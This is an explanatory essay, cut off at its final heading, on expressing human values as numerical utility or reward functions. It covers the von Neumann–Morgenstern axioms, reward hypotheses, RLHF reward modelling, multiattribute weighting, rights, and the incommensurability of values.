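# Expressing human values as numerical utilities: one number for many values, and the difficulty of saying what we want

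## Preferences, utilities and rewards: how numbers are put on outcomes

A utility function assigns a real number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that someone prefers. An outcome is a complete description of how things turn out, in every respect that matters to the choice. Economists use utility functions to describe how people choose, philosophers use them to state what a rational choice would be, and AI researchers use them to set what a machine will pursue. Utility functions are practical because once every outcome has a number, choosing among a thousand options means finding the largest number. Whoever set the numbers has already decided the trade-offs, such as how much extra speed justifies a given loss of safety.

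In 1789 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used the word "utility" for pleasure and pain. Economists gradually stopped trying to measure feelings and ranked outcomes by preference instead. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numerical utilities from a person's choices between gambles. Putting numbers on outcomes has since become an engineering problem in machine learning, because the usual training methods need a number to maximise and somebody has to supply it. People disagree about whether a single numerical function can represent human values, and about whose values it should represent. Much of that disagreement depends on how much information the numbers carry, which is usually less than it appears.

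### Rankings and ordinal utility

Decision theorists start from comparisons. A person weakly prefers option A to option B if they find A at least as good as B. If they also find B at least as good as A, they are indifferent between the two. Otherwise, they strictly prefer A.

Scholars disagree about what a preference is. Revealed preference theory, popular among economists, equates preference with choice, so a person prefers whatever they pick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists think of preference as a judgment that explains the choice. If preference is just choice, preferences are automatically complete (they rank every pair of options or count the two equal), since a person who has to choose will pick something. Preferences understood as judgments can have gaps, because a thoughtful person may have no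 view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty.

Preferences are transitive if someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. If preferences are transitive and have no gaps, then for any finite set of options there is a utility function that matches them. We can build one by ordering the options from worst to best, with ties sharing a place, and numbering the places. If someone prefers the train to the bus and the bus to walking, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 will do, and so will 1,000, 2 and −7. This is called ordinal utility because it records only the order of the options, so any renumbering that keeps the order is equally correct.

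Ordinal utilities only record the order of someone's preferences, so averaging them can give arbitrary results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two pairs of options, where a fair coin decides which member of a pair you get. The options in the first pair have ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and those in the second have 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first pair looks better. Replacing the 5 with 10 keeps all four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second pair now looks better even though nobody's preferences have changed.

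When there are infinitely many options, a single number sometimes cannot capture even the order of someone's preferences. For example, someone might compare outcomes by safety and use cost only to break exact ties, where both vary continuously. These preferences are complete and transitive, but no utility function represents them. Each level of safety would need its own interval on the number line to fit every possible cost, and the line cannot hold that many intervals without overlap.

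### Measuring strength of preference with gambles

A cardinal, or interval, utility function represents how much better one outcome is than another. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 that probabilities could be used to measure these differences, and von Neumann and Morgenstern later worked out the idea in full.

The procedure is the standard gamble. Give the best outcome the number 1 and the worst the number 0. Now take some outcome C in between and offer the person a choice: C for certain, or a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. When p is close to 1 the person will take the lottery, and when it is close to 0 the person will take C. Somewhere between lies a value of p at which the person does not mind which. If that value is 80%, then

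u(C) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

In the encyclopedia's version, you rank three holidays, with Cardiff first, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If you like Bangkok exactly as much as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up your scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If you like Bangkok only as much as a lottery with a very low chance of Cardiff, you evidently don't think Bangkok is much better than Amsterdam.

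This calculation assumes that a lottery's value is its expected utility, the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by the probability of each prize. Why should anyone value lotteries that way?

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered by deriving the averaging rule solely from four conditions on preferences, called axioms. These apply to lotteries as well as to sure outcomes. The fruit in these examples comes from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), a paper on goals in machine learning.

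- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Offered an apple or a banana, the person can name a favourite or say that they are equally good, which is different from having no view.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers an apple to chocolate.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. There is a weighting of the coin at which the person would as soon flip for apple or chocolate as take the banana.
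- Independence: mixing the same third thing, in the same proportion, into both options does not change the preference between them. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an equally weighted coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

By the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the person always ranks lotteries by the expected value of u.

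The proof mostly repeats the standard gamble. Continuity guarantees that each outcome has a matching lottery between the best and the worst outcomes. Suppose the matching chances of the best outcome are 80% for C and 30% for D, and a lottery gives C or D on the toss of a fair coin. Independence means the person can replace C and D with their matching lotteries. The result is half of an 80% chance plus half of a 30% chance, which is a 55% chance of the best outcome and a 45% chance of the worst. Every lottery, however complicated, reduces in the same way to a single chance of the best outcome. A person who prefers a higher chance of the best outcome will rank lotteries by that chance, which equals the expected utility.

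This does not show that people have numbers in their heads, or that they are selfish, since the outcomes can include the welfare of strangers. It is also compatible with caution about money. If someone prefers $900 for certain to an even chance of $2,000 or nothing, their utility for $900 is more than halfway from their utility for $0 to their utility for $2,000.

All of the axioms have critics. People have long disputed whether rationality requires completeness. Continuity seems wrong to many people when one of the outcomes is death, because they say that no chance of dying, however small, would be worth $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. That seems a fair reply to the usual examples, though it doesn't show that every value trades off against every other at some probability. *Beyond Scalar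 Rewards*, a 2025 paper on reward design, singles out continuity, among the four axioms, as the reason a single number is enough. Without it, preferences that meet the other three may need a list of numbers in order of priority.

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to independence. Suppose one ticket will be drawn from a hundred. You can have $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn, or a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the sure money. Now suppose those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, so that you choose between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500. Many of the same people now choose the $2,500. No utility function fits both choices. With u($0) set at zero, the first choice requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires the opposite.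 People who choose this way can explain why (it would be galling to end up with nothing when $2,400 was certain), and decision theorists still disagree about whether they are making a mistake.

Lotteries also have stated probabilities, which most decisions lack. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit has, at best, weather statistics that may not apply that day. Leonard Savage addressed this in 1954 by starting from preferences between acts whose results depend on how the world turns out. Savage used a longer list of axioms to derive both a probability function for the person's beliefs and a utility function for their desires from these preferences.

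### What the scale leaves open

The 0 and 1 in the standard gamble were arbitrary. Someone else could put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, and Bangkok would then be at 4, three quarters of the way between them. The new numbers are the old ones multiplied by four, plus one, and they represent the same preferences. In general, if u represents a person's preferences over lotteries, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b. The preferences determine the scale except for its zero and its unit.

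So "twice as good" has no meaning on such a scale. Two outcomes at 0.4 and 0.8 move to 2.6 and 4.2 under the same conversion, and the second is no longer double the first. Similarly, 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. The conversion does preserve the ratios between gaps. On either holiday scale, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

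People's utilities can't be compared using their preferences alone. Suppose you and a friend rank the three cities in the same order, and both put Bangkok level with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. Your utility functions can then be identical, even though your friend may love Cardiff while you merely find it the least bad of the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this could hold even if the two of you agreed about every option, including lotteries. Giving everyone a scale from 0 to 1 makes the numbers look comparable, but it assumes that each person's best outcome counts the same, and no fact about anyone's preferences supports that assumption. Adding up utilities across a population therefore always requires an assumption from outside the theorem.

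### Two meanings of utility

Bentham's utility was a quantity of feeling, while the utility in the theorem summarizes preferences, and the two can differ. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) gives them separate names: experienced utility is the pleasure and pain a person lives through, and decision utility is the weight an outcome has in choice. In the paper's example, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and reaches for either toaster indifferently, so the two have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

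People with normal memories show a milder version of this. Patients undergoing a colonoscopy in a Toronto hospital reported their discomfort every minute and later rated the total pain. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average, with wide variation, but length had almost no relation to the rating (a correlation of 0.03). The average of the worst moment and the final moments predicted the rating much better (0.67). In a further trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was unpleasant, though for many patients it was less painful than what came before. These patients rated the procedure better even though they had endured more discomfort. Since people in related experiments generally chose to repeat whichever episode they remembered more favourably, an observer who inferred utility from choices would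 sometimes rank the more painful option higher.

People can also have preferences about things they will never experience. A parent may care a great deal about how a child fares after the parent's death, when the parent can no longer feel anything about the result. Kahneman and colleagues do not treat pleasure and pain as the only things that matter, and they apply their measure where a separate value judgment has already identified experience as relevant. They do argue that feeling has a natural zero, "neither pleasant nor unpleasant", which preference scales lack, and that this gives some support to comparisons between people. Anyone who uses the theorem's numbers as a measure of happiness wrongly assumes that they have such a zero.

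### From outcomes to steps

Most outcomes matter in several respects. Scalarisation turns scores on several values into one number, most often by multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results. The Pareto frontier is the set of options for which no alternative does better on one value without doing worse on another. If all the weights are positive, an option with the highest weighted sum is always on the frontier, but some options on the frontier may not have the highest sum under any choice of weights.

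Reinforcement learning trains a program that acts over time. After each action, the program observes what happens and receives a number, the reward, and training pushes it towards behaviour that accumulates as much reward as possible. A reward function scores each step as it happens, whereas a utility function scores the whole history once it is over. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward.

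If the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, the hypothesis follows directly from the four axioms. The reward at each step is the change in the utility of the history up to that point, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing such a reward takes a complete memory of the past. Practitioners want a reward that depends only on the latest step, and that requires a fifth axiom. In its simplest form, suppose a fair coin will decide whether you get a splendid evening or a dull one, and one of the two will begin with an hour in a queue. The axiom requires you to be indifferent to which one does. With this axiom added, the value of any history equals the reward for its first step plus the value of the rest, which may be scaled down by a discount factor. The discount factor lets the queue shrink the difference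 between the two evenings, but not reverse it. Someone so tired after queuing that they would prefer the dull evening can still satisfy the four original axioms, but no reward function of this kind expresses their preferences.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) similarly concluded in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that the familiar plain sum of rewards needs a stronger constraint on preferences than the original axioms provide. Other researchers looked for tasks that no step-by-step reward captures. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), as an ordering of policies and as an ordering of histories. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that they found such tasks under each definition.

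A system can choose a different plan depending on whether its utility function is applied to the complete outcome or to each step along the way. Suppose a relief program serves two villages, and its designers want the worse-off village to do as well as possible, so utility is the smaller of the two villages' supplies. One plan sends ten tonnes to the north on Monday and ten to the south on Tuesday. Another sends four tonnes to each on Monday and nothing afterward. The plans score 10 and 4 on the complete outcome. If each day is scored separately and the scores are added, they get 0 and 4, because on each day of the first plan one village receives nothing. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes these two ways of applying a utility function, and says the daily version is right in some cases, such as when a dangerous combination is bad at the moment it occurs. The two versions agree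 if the utility is a weighted sum, which may be one reason the distinction is easy to miss.

### Learning the numbers from comparisons

People can write the reward for a chess program by hand, but they can't list everything that makes a chatbot's reply good. They can usually tell which of two replies is better, though, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons of replies and fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. A penalty normally limits how much the language model changes in the third step. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes problems, such as mathematics, whose answers a program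 can check.

The comparisons are homely things. In an example from Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a student asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment. One reply suggests an apology and a new date. The other recommends saying you were busy, because professors have to deal with it. To get from such choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers reply a to reply b depends only on the difference between their scores r(a) and r(b):

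P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. The probability of choosing the higher-scored option is about 73% when the gap is 1, about 88% when it is 2 and about 95% when it is 3. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Zeng and colleagues start from complete and transitive preferences, as the older theory does, and then add random noise to each score because people choose differently on different occasions. The noise turns an order into distances, as gambles did for von Neumann and Morgenstern. The zero is still arbitrary, because adding ten to every score for a given prompt changes no prediction, so the scores are not unique until someone fixes one of them. A gap in scores measures how reliably people choose one reply over another, not necessarily how much they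 care. If almost everyone slightly prefers the shorter of two replies, that reply scores much higher. The standard method also treats disagreement among the people comparing replies as noise around a single shared score, even when, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, they hold different values.

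## The case for a single utility function

Defenders of a single utility function usually start from the fact that acting means trading values off. A hospital that stocks too little blood runs short, and one that stocks too much throws some away. The nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts balanced these losses with every order. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes questioning the nurse about shortage and waste for a doctoral dissertation and turning the answers into a utility function. The nurse had no scientific training, but the questioning went smoothly. Keeney came to suspect that willingness to think hard about consequences matters more for this work than a quantitative education.

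Among options on the Pareto frontier, any gain on one objective means a loss on another, so whoever chooses has to decide how much gain makes up for how much loss. For Keeney, the only remaining question is whether to do this formally or informally. Analysts might spend several person-years modelling a policy's effects, and an official would then weigh those effects in perhaps a week.

Leaving the exchange rates unstated can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a transport ministry pays for barriers at rail crossings that cost £4 million for each life they save, and turns down road improvements that would save a life for £1 million. The ministry has set two prices on a life, though its officials may say they never set one, and moving £4 million from rail to road would save three more people. If the officials have a reason for the difference (perhaps rail passengers have less control over the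 danger), they can state it and include it in the utility function. Some theorists go further and argue that a trader could exploit anyone whose preferences fit no utility function. The economist John Harsanyi extended the case from one person's values to a whole society's.

A single choice reveals little about someone's exchange rate between two values. Someone who gives up £4,000 of salary for ten more days of holiday shows only that the ten days are worth at least £4,000 to them. Their choices over several years may fit no single rate. So the fact that everyone trades values off doesn't prove that everyone already has exchange rates. A defender of a single utility function can accept this and reply that people should decide on a rate openly. That is a good reply for a ministry that makes the same kind of choice every month, but a weaker one for a choice someone makes once in a lifetime.

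### More than a weighted sum

A utility function can combine its ingredients in any way its designer likes. It doesn't have to be the crude sum many people worry about, in which enough convenience always makes up for a death. It can include diminishing returns. In an example from the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), an emergency service gains 50 points on a 100-point scale by going from 80 calls handled an hour to 100, but only about 10 by going from 180 to 200. The function can also include interactions and steep penalties. A self-driving taxi might lose a point for each minute of delay and a million for a fatal crash, and get no credit for saving energy on a trip that ends in a fatal crash.

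Functions this flexible are hard to obtain by asking people. Six attributes with ten levels each make a million possible outcomes, too many for anyone to assess through standard gambles. In 1976 Keeney and Howard Raiffa published *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, a book on how to build the function from smaller pieces. In their method, the analyst gives each objective a scale, called an attribute, such as pounds of salary or days of holiday, and then checks whether the person's preferences meet certain independence conditions.

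- Preferential independence: the rate at which you would trade two attributes doesn't depend on the levels of the others. If you would give up £300 of salary for another day of holiday, you would do so whether your commute took ten minutes or an hour.
- Utility independence: your choices between gambles on one attribute don't depend on where the others stand. If £42,000 for certain is as good to you as an even chance of £40,000 or £45,000, this is true with 20 days of holiday and with 30.

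With two attributes, each must be utility independent of the other. With three or more, it is enough that one attribute is utility independent of the rest and that every pair containing it is preferentially independent of the others. The utility function must then take either an additive form,

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ,

or a multiplicative one,

1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ).

Each of u₁, u₂ and so on scores one attribute from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and k₁, k₂ and so on are the weights. If the weights add up to 1, the additive form applies. If they add up to less than 1, the extra constant k is positive, and doing well on two attributes together is worth more than the sum of the two gains made separately. If they add up to more than 1, k is negative, and the attributes partly substitute for each other. The weights determine k, because the outcome that is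 best on every attribute must score 1.

These forms are practical because the person never has to trade off more than two attributes at once, or consider a gamble in which more than one attribute varies. The Government Analysis Function suggests listening for the phrase "it depends". If someone says the noise they would accept for a shorter commute depends on how often they will work from home, their preferences may not be independent. Redefining the attributes often solves the problem, and more general formulas exist for when it doesn't. Keeney describes a study in which twenty US Air Force pilots rated the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers used one of these general formulas, with eight scaling constants, tested it against each pilot's choices between forty pairs of landings, and found the results satisfactory.

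### Two jobs and the meaning of a weight

Suppose Job A pays £40,000 with 30 days of holiday, and Job B pays £44,000 with 20 days. You feel that pay matters more, so you weight it 70% and holiday 30%. On each attribute, you score the better job 1 and the worse job 0. Job B gets 0.7 for its pay and Job A gets 0.3 for its holiday, so you take Job B. If Job B paid only £40,100, it would still be the better-paid job and still score 0.7, so you would give up ten days of holiday for £100.

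The error was to weight pay and holiday in the abstract. A weight compares the step from worst to best on one attribute with the step from worst to best on another, so it means nothing until someone has specified those levels. The usual remedy is swing weighting. You imagine a job with the worst level of both attributes, £40,000 and 20 days, and choose which one you would raise to its best level if you could raise only one. You then judge how much the other improvement is worth by comparison.

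Say that each extra day of holiday is worth £300 to you, so that the ten days are worth £3,000. The correct weights then depend on the range of pay:

| Range of pay | Range of holiday | Weight on pay | Weight on holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40,000 to £40,100 | 20 to 30 days | 3% | 97% |
| £40,000 to £44,000 | 20 to 30 days | 57% | 43% |
| £30,000 to £50,000 | 20 to 30 days | 87% | 13% |

Your preferences are the same in every row. At £44,000, Job B is better by the equivalent of £1,000, and both wider ranges give that result. At £40,100, Job B is worse by £2,900.

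This calculation assumes that pay and holiday don't interact, which you can check with two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives you £44,000 and 30 days, and tails gives you £40,000 and 20 days. In the second, heads gives you £44,000 and 20 days, and tails gives you £40,000 and 30 days. Both tosses offer the same chances of each salary and each holiday allowance, so they are equally good under the additive form. Someone who loves expensive travel might prefer the first, because money and free time are worth more to them together. Suppose this person's standard gambles put high pay with short holidays at 0.5 and low pay with long holidays at 0.3, on a scale where the worst combination is 0 and the best is 1. These add up to 0.8, and the missing 0.2 is the value of having both:

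u = 0.5p + 0.3h + 0.2ph,

where p and h are the scores for pay and holiday. This is the multiplicative form with k = 4/3. The first toss is worth 0.5 and the second 0.4.

People often fail to adjust their weights to the range. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which weights based directly on importance did not adjust properly to the range. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, compares such experiments on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the right amount. Direct importance weights scored 0.12 in one study, while swing weights scored 0.62. Monat also imagines a buyer who gives price a weight of 70% when choosing among three cars priced between $15,900 and $16,100. If the weight isn't adjusted for range, the cheapest car wins easily, even though it is worse than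 the others on most other attributes and better on none.

Monat prefers to keep importance weights and fix the ends of each scale in advance, at the best and worst levels the buyer can realistically imagine. This prevents a trivial difference in price from spanning the whole scale. But the weights still depend on where the buyer sets the ends, so "importance" is still relative to a range.

The answers also depend on how the questions are asked. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) had 336 people compare apartments by adjusting pairs of options until they were equally good. The weights changed depending on whether the researchers built the pairs around the most or least important attribute, and using both reduced the bias. A utility function is therefore partly a product of the interview. Defenders can fairly answer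 that unaided judgment is also biased and leaves no numbers to check. But this supports using the function to help people decide, which is a weaker claim than saying it measures values they already had.

### Whether reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a bolder claim for the single number. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising one reward in a rich environment. For example, a squirrel trying to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and keep other squirrels from stealing them. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. It discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead, although nobody rewarded either skill separately. Silver and colleagues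 acknowledge that such games are far narrower than the natural world and present their general claim as a conjecture.

They also distinguish it from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which concerns whether rewards can express every goal. The difference matters for human values because a system could become highly capable by maximising a number that leaves out almost everything people care about. In one of their examples, a system earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to the single reward partly on safety grounds.

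Bowling and colleagues proved when the reward hypothesis holds. A reward based only on the latest step can express a goal if and only if the preferences behind the goal meet five conditions: the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) and a fifth that limits how an early step, such as an hour in a queue, can affect the value of what follows. For preferences that meet all five, they also give an efficient procedure for constructing the reward from comparisons.

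This is a strong result for the single-number view because it replaces a vague dispute about whether rewards are rich enough with one about five specific conditions. Expected utility also lets designers state which outcomes they want without knowing how the environment works, a practical advantage that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* acknowledges while developing an alternative.

Bowling and colleagues are more confident in some of the five conditions than in others. They regard circular preferences as incoherent. On completeness, they cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of whether virtues such as justice and mercy are comparable, and versions of utility theory that do without the axiom. They find independence intuitive once explained, but note that it made early readers sceptical of the whole theory. David Abel, who worked on the theorem, later raised both doubts again with Ho and Harutyunyan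 in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They point out that anyone who writes a reward function has already ruled out incomparable values and some attitudes to risk, and they recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals.

The theorem also depends on how one defines "goal". Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference over histories, and count one policy as better than another if, from some point on, its results are always preferable. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this a natural reading but only one of several. Under this definition, two policies that produce identical histories are equally good, so no such reward can express a preference about what an assistant would have done in an emergency that never happened.

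Psychologists have found that people's choices break the axioms in many ways. Bowling and colleagues reply that people's behavior is separate from their goals, and they assume that goals can be stated rationally. This assumption is reasonable for an engineer deciding what a machine should do, but it is harder to accept for someone who doubts that human values fit the axioms.

### Rights and promises

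Many people believe some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results. Suppose you promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, but another friend has offered to do it instead and you would enjoy a day at the beach. The beach seems better if an outcome records only whether the furniture gets moved and how much everyone enjoys the day. But an outcome covers everything that matters to the choice, so "furniture moved, promise kept" and "furniture moved, promise broken" can be different outcomes with different utilities. Philosophers call this strategy consequentialising.

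Whether going to the beach on Saturday breaks a promise depends on what you said on Tuesday. If a machine receives its reward step by step, a reward based only on Saturday's events can't reflect that. Bowling and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which a system may take either of two actions in one situation as long as it takes the other in the next. This preference violates their fifth condition. Researchers have solved the problem by making the reward depend on a record of the relevant past as well.

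Rights are harder to include. Suppose a surgeon can stop two colleagues from each operating on a patient without consent, but only by operating on a third patient without consent. If the utility function subtracts the same amount for every violation, the surgeon should operate, since one violation is better than two. Most people who believe patients have a right not to be operated on without consent would say the surgeon must not. To express their view, we have to include who committed each violation in the description of the outcome, and give extra weight to the surgeon's own violations in the surgeon's utility function. Each colleague's function would do the same for that colleague's violations, so the three functions would rank the same events differently. Each function can guide its own surgeon, but none measures how good the world is from everyone's point of view.

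Another question is how large the penalty should be. With any finite penalty, a big enough benefit justifies violating the right. An infinite penalty breaks continuity. It would also make avoiding violations override every other aim, because almost everything people do carries some tiny risk of violating someone's rights.

A designer might instead set a limit on the risk. Suppose a company wants to process records as quickly as possible, with at most a 2% chance of exposing private data. Plan A saves five hours with no risk, and Plan B saves nine hours with a 4% risk, so the company picks A. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the company uses the chosen plan or a risk-free one that saves one hour. Choosing A saves three hours on average. Choosing B saves five, with an overall risk of 2%, which is within the limit, so the company switches to B. Mixing the same third plan into both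 options has reversed the company's preference, which violates independence.

Bowling and colleagues show that limits of this kind can violate both independence and continuity, and identify another problem. If the coin selects Plan B, the company is about to run a 4% risk that its own rule forbids, and its only justification is that the coin might have landed the other way. Bowling and colleagues think a goal that depends on a past that never happened is much harder to defend than a general rejection of independence. Their argument counts against limits on average risk but leaves open whether some acts should be forbidden outright.

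If the description of an outcome can include anything, the theory may no longer rule anything out. A utility function that assigns 1 to whatever a person actually does and 0 to everything else makes that person a utility maximiser. Silver and colleagues accept that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour, which is why they say they intend their own hypothesis to be much stronger. Redescribing outcomes can also remove apparent violations of the axioms. The people in Allais's example violate independence only if winning nothing is the same outcome in both choices, and they could say that winning nothing is worse after turning down a certain $2,400. Someone with circular preferences could likewise say that an apple chosen over a banana is a different outcome from an apple chosen over chocolate.

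The theory keeps its content if people decide how to describe outcomes before looking at the choices, and treat two outcomes as different only when they can explain why one might be better. A broken promise meets this standard. People can say why it matters, and their reason bears on other choices, such as how much trouble they should take to keep their word. The two apples don't meet it unless some further fact could make one better. Deciding which differences count is a value judgment, and the axioms don't help with it.

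In engineering, a system's sensors and memory often determine in advance how situations can be described, and then the theory does rule things out. For example, step-by-step rewards can't capture some tasks, and Abel and Ho restate a proof that every finite environment has such tasks. If a machine keeps no record of its promises, no step-by-step reward can make it treat breaking a promise differently from never having made one.

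## The case that some values have no common measure

Even with a full description of an outcome, including any broken promises, somebody still has to judge how much a broken promise matters compared with everything else. Value pluralists doubt that there is always a correct amount. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, a value pluralist, argued in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* that people have many goals, that these goals compete, and that some of them have no common measure. He thought that grading all values on one scale would make moral decision "an operation which a slide rule could, in principle, perform".

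A utility function can handle competing values, since its purpose is to trade them off, but Berlin's claim that they have no common measure does threaten it. He supports that claim mostly from ordinary experience, in which people choose between ends that seem equally ultimate. He adds that faith in a single formula has helped tyrants justify any sacrifice, which is a good reason to distrust people who say they have found the formula but has little bearing on whether one exists. Berlin also thinks that people can and must weigh values, as when a society limits liberty for the sake of security or equality, or makes children go to school. Pluralists therefore need to explain how people can weigh values that have no common measure, and two later philosophers, Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang, have tried to.

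### Units, comparisons and parity

Writers on this subject use "incommensurable" for several different claims, which have different consequences for utility functions.

- Some values have no common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces the idea to Greek geometry. The diagonal of a square is plainly longer than the side, but no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. In the same way, a lifetime's achievement adds more to your life than a slice of apple pie, though nobody can say how many slices it is worth.
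- Some options cannot be compared. Raz imagines a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, and they aren't equally good. On Raz's view, nothing further relates them.
- Some options are on a par. Chang agrees that neither career is better and that they aren't equal, but thinks we can still compare them. Parity is a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equal.

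The lack of a common unit doesn't by itself prevent a utility function from representing a person's values. In the standard gamble, a person chooses which of two lotteries they prefer, and anyone who could make all such choices consistently would have a utility function. They wouldn't have to say how many slices of pie an achievement is worth. The function doesn't need a fixed exchange rate either. The philosopher David Wiggins describes values that have no general rate of exchange across all situations, which is compatible with there being a right answer in each one. A utility function can allow for this by including interactions between the values. Incomparability and parity are a problem because they violate completeness, the requirement that a person either rank any two options or count them equal.

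Some philosophers reject these distinctions. In *Incommensurability and moral value*, Reiff (2013) argues that values without a common measure can't be compared at all, and that morality as we know it presupposes such values. The example of the achievement and the pie makes the first claim hard to accept.

### The small-improvement argument

Several philosophers, from the 1950s onwards, developed the usual argument against calling the two careers equally good. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies it to a student described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who during the Second World War could either join the Free French and fight or stay with his mother, who had already lost one son. Suppose the student knows exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare.

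1. He judges that going is neither better nor worse than staying.
2. He learns that he would contribute slightly more than he had thought, perhaps because his unit needs someone who speaks German. Going is now a little better than it was.
3. He still doesn't judge that going is better than staying.
4. If going and staying had been equally good, anything better than going would also have been better than staying. So they were not equally good.

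No utility function fits these judgments. The first judgment implies that neither option has a higher number than the other, so both must have the same number, say 50. The improved version of going must then have a number above 50, which ranks it above staying and contradicts the third judgment. The same contradiction arises whatever number the two options share.

The improvement has to be small, since the student would presumably go if his presence would end the war tomorrow. Within some range, though, improvements leave him undecided. If the options were tied, even a slight improvement would settle the choice, as a penny off would between two shops selling the same kettle at the same price. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, insists that the improvement must also count towards whatever the person is comparing, because adding a beach holiday to one side would change the question. Chang also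 cites experimental work suggesting that people do make judgments of this kind.

### Ignorance

Some philosophers think that one of the student's options is better, or the two are exactly equal, and he can't tell which. His first and third judgments then express doubt. If staying is worth 50 and going could be worth anything from 40 to 60, learning that going is worth one more than he thought would leave him undecided. On this view, a complete utility function exists, but the student doesn't know it. He should treat his choice like any other under uncertainty, by thinking harder or averaging over the possibilities. A machine could in principle learn the function and tell him the answer.

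In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) replies with a case in which ignorance seems impossible. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. You are the authority on how the drinks taste to you, so you don't seem to be missing anything. One objection is that your memory of the coffee fades while you drink the tea, so Chang suggests comparing two dresses hanging side by side instead.

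A sceptic could grant that taste is a special case and still hold that careers and wars have a true ranking. Against this, Chang describes a committee that must say which of two philosophers has shown more talent. The members read everything, consult widely, argue, and conclude that neither has shown more. They have positive evidence for that conclusion, and anyone who thinks such committees are always wrong should explain why careful people keep making the mistake. This shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the question, because people can be ignorant about values as well as outcomes. Even with perfect forecasts, Sartre's student may not know how much a son owes his mother.

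### Vagueness

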